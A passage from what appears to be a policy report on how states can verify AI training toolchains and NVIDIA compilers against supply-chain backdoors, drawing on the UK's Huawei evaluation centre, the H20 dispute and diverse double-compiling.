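The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 two years later. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations, about one per person, and three studies of whole networks. New recruits typically waited six months for clearance, and the requirements ruled out a significant number of applicants. Huawei has always paid for the centre, a UK minister told a parliamentary committee in 2020 (reported by Verdict). The running cost does not seem to be public, but the 2018 budget was 160% of the previous year's, partly because the centre moved to new premises. If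 I guess that each person cost £150,000 a year with overheads, 39 staff would cost about £6 million a year. That is much less than the cost of a frontier training run, so recruiting the staff is probably harder than funding them.

The US then disrupted the arrangement by restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. The restrictions delayed some of the centre's tools and led Huawei to redesign products with different components. The UK had to move the centre into a separate company to keep it working. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared tighter US rules would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance. A state that relies on inspecting a foreign supplier should plan for a similar interruption.

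### Other access schemes, the H20 dispute and official guidance

Most source-access schemes give governments less than the UK had. Microsoft has let governments read Windows source code under a confidential programme since 2003, and China was among the first to join. Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government banned its products, and says visitors can rebuild its software from source and compare the result with the released version. A state should ask for this kind of rebuild, using a compiler it chooses.

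A dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for sale in China under US export rules, shows how little a government can settle without such access. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and supply supporting documents. The regulator cited US calls for chips that could report their location. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would help hackers. Neither side appears to have published evidence that a third party could test.

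DDC on the compilers would not have resolved this, because the allegation concerned the chip. Wheeler adds that chip designers often license blocks of circuitry from other firms on terms that forbid them to learn what is inside, so a chip company could deny a backdoor in good faith without being able to know whether the denial was true.

In 2022 the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies published a supply-chain guide for software developers that lists reproducible builds among its advanced measures. The guide is only advice, and official guidance does not yet seem to recommend diverse double-compiling or a compiler bootstrapped from a readable seed. A state that wants either will have to write the requirement itself.

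### Six steps for any state

The first six steps do not depend on NVIDIA's cooperation. The first three address the kinds of attack that have happened, and the fourth addresses self-copying attacks.

| Step | What it verifies or prevents | Known cost | Evidence for an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect accounts and build servers, and require two people to approve each change | One stolen password is not enough to alter a build | No published figure for a training stack | List of accounts that can change a build, and the results of a test break-in |
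| 2. Archive every input with its hash and build without a network | No undeclared file enters the build | Storage, and slower upgrades | The hashes, and a log of an offline build |
| 3. Build the open tools on two unrelated machines and compare | Nobody altered one of the builds, as in SolarWinds | Engineers' time to trace harmless differences | Matching hashes, or a cause for every mismatch |
| 4. Build a host compiler from a readable seed and use it for DDC | No self-copying attack in the tools covered | 17 to 18 hours of computing in Jansen's bootstrap, which was one person's thesis project | The seed, all hashes, and the origin of each machine |
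| 5. Compare the PTX for every recorded kernel | The host compiler did not make Triton or XLA alter those kernels | Little equipment, but no published trial | Both sets of PTX, and records showing that training used them |
| 6. Test the compiled model on the hardware it will use | Compilation has not changed the behaviour that the tests cover | Computing time on that hardware | Test results tied to the hashes of the model and cubins |

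A reviewer should not accept a file prepared entirely by the people under review. At each step, the reviewer should make at least one choice that the state could not predict, such as which kernels to recompile or which second compiler to use. The reviewer should also find out what earlier audits left out. For example, Ernst & Young audited the Huawei centre every year, but only for its independence from headquarters. The agreed scope excluded the quality of the technical work and physical access to the building.

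What to do about `ptxas` and NVIDIA's other closed tools depends on the state's relationship with the company.

### A state with legal authority over the vendor

The US has jurisdiction over NVIDIA, and China has jurisdiction over Huawei. A state with jurisdiction over a chip vendor can try to obtain the source code of the vendor's compiler, by agreement or by law, and has little reason to begin with a replacement for `ptxas`.

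| Next step | What it verifies | Cost | Evidence for an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Require complete build records, and have the vendor rebuild its own release | The records are good enough for DDC | Possibly years: Huawei's pilot began in 2017 and eight builds matched in 2019 | The hash of the rebuilt file and of the file customers received |
| 8. Run DDC on `ptxas`, the linker and the driver's compiler | Each binary matches its source | A secure site and a few engineers | The name and history of the second compiler, and a repeat run with one that the reviewer picks |
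| 9. Read the source | The source itself contains nothing malicious | The largest cost: the UK centre's 39 people are a rough upper guide | Who read which files, and what faults they found |
| 10. Require a match for every later release | The result stays valid after an update | Small, if the vendor's build produces the match automatically | Published hashes for each release |

The UK's experience suggests that the order or agreement should require all the source code, set deadlines, and require a match produced by the vendor's normal build. A state that accepts a one-off demonstration may have to start again with the next release.

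Authority over the vendor also makes the state's findings less convincing abroad. A government that can order NVIDIA to hand over its source might also be able to order it to add a backdoor. Foreign customers will want their own engineers at step 8, with a compiler they bring themselves.

### A state cut off from the vendor

A state under export controls cannot expect source code or support from the vendor, and perhaps not even updates. It is also an obvious target for a specially altered copy, particularly if it gets its chips and software through intermediaries.

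| Next step | What it verifies | Cost | Evidence for an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Keep one version of the toolkit and driver, and compare copies from unrelated sources | Nobody altered this state's copy alone | No later fixes or support for new chips | The hash and origin of each copy |
| 8. Freeze the cubins, inspect them and run them against independent versions | The kernels show no payload that the tools can detect | Under five hours of computing to lift about 12,000 kernels, then much longer to read those that the tools cannot handle | A list of those kernels, and who read them |
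| 9. Write a replacement for `ptxas` that covers the kernels in use | The closed assembler is no longer needed | A small expert team, and perhaps slower training | Source, instruction timings, and tests on the chip |
| 10. Move important runs to chips whose compiler the state can build | Machine code matches source | Less choice of hardware, and possibly lower speed | A DDC run that reaches the machine code |

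Step 7 is urgent because it is easier while the state can still obtain copies from several places. The choice between the last two steps depends on how many NVIDIA chips the state already has. A replacement assembler makes sense for a large existing stock, and new hardware makes more sense for a state that would have to rebuild its data centres anyway. AMD's compiler is open, but AMD is also an American company, so the same export controls may apply. With a domestic supplier, the state again has legal authority over the vendor, and it should use that authority to get the compiler's source code.

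New domestic hardware also has to be checked. When Huawei replaced American components, the UK centre expected to need more staff to examine the new products and warned that it might have to examine fewer products.

### An ally that only buys

An ally cannot compel NVIDIA to do anything, but it can choose what to buy. The UK had no legal authority over Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, but it got source code, engineers' time and a centre that Huawei paid for, because Huawei wanted to sell in the UK. A single small customer would have much less influence over NVIDIA, especially while demand for its chips is high.

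| Next step | What it verifies | Cost | Evidence for an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Compare the hashes of all closed files with other buyers | The ally did not receive a special copy | Almost nothing | Signed lists from several countries |
| 8. Before buying, decide which models need an open compiler, and order hardware for them | DDC can cover those models down to machine code | Hardware choice, and staff who know a second platform | The reason for each decision, and a trial DDC run |
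| 9. Ask for access jointly with other buyers, and send engineers to any official check of `ptxas` | The binary matches its source | A share of one centre's staff | A report from the ally's own engineers |
| 10. Inspect the cubins of the most sensitive models that still use `ptxas` | As for a state that is cut off | Specialists for each important run | As for a state that is cut off |

Countries can probably share analysis of NVIDIA's tools more easily than they could for Huawei's equipment. In 2019 the UK centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and it could not use other countries' analyses because it had no evidence that they ran the same software. NVIDIA publishes its toolkit for its customers in general. If two countries hold a `ptxas` with the same hash, one DDC run covers both, provided both trust the people who ran it.

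An ally should also make sure that its copyright law and its contracts with NVIDIA allow its engineers to study the machine code and write a compatible assembler, even if it has no plans to build one. This precaution costs little. Wheeler warns that any legal limit on writing an independent implementation of a programming language endangers everyone who depends on that language, since DDC needs a second implementation.
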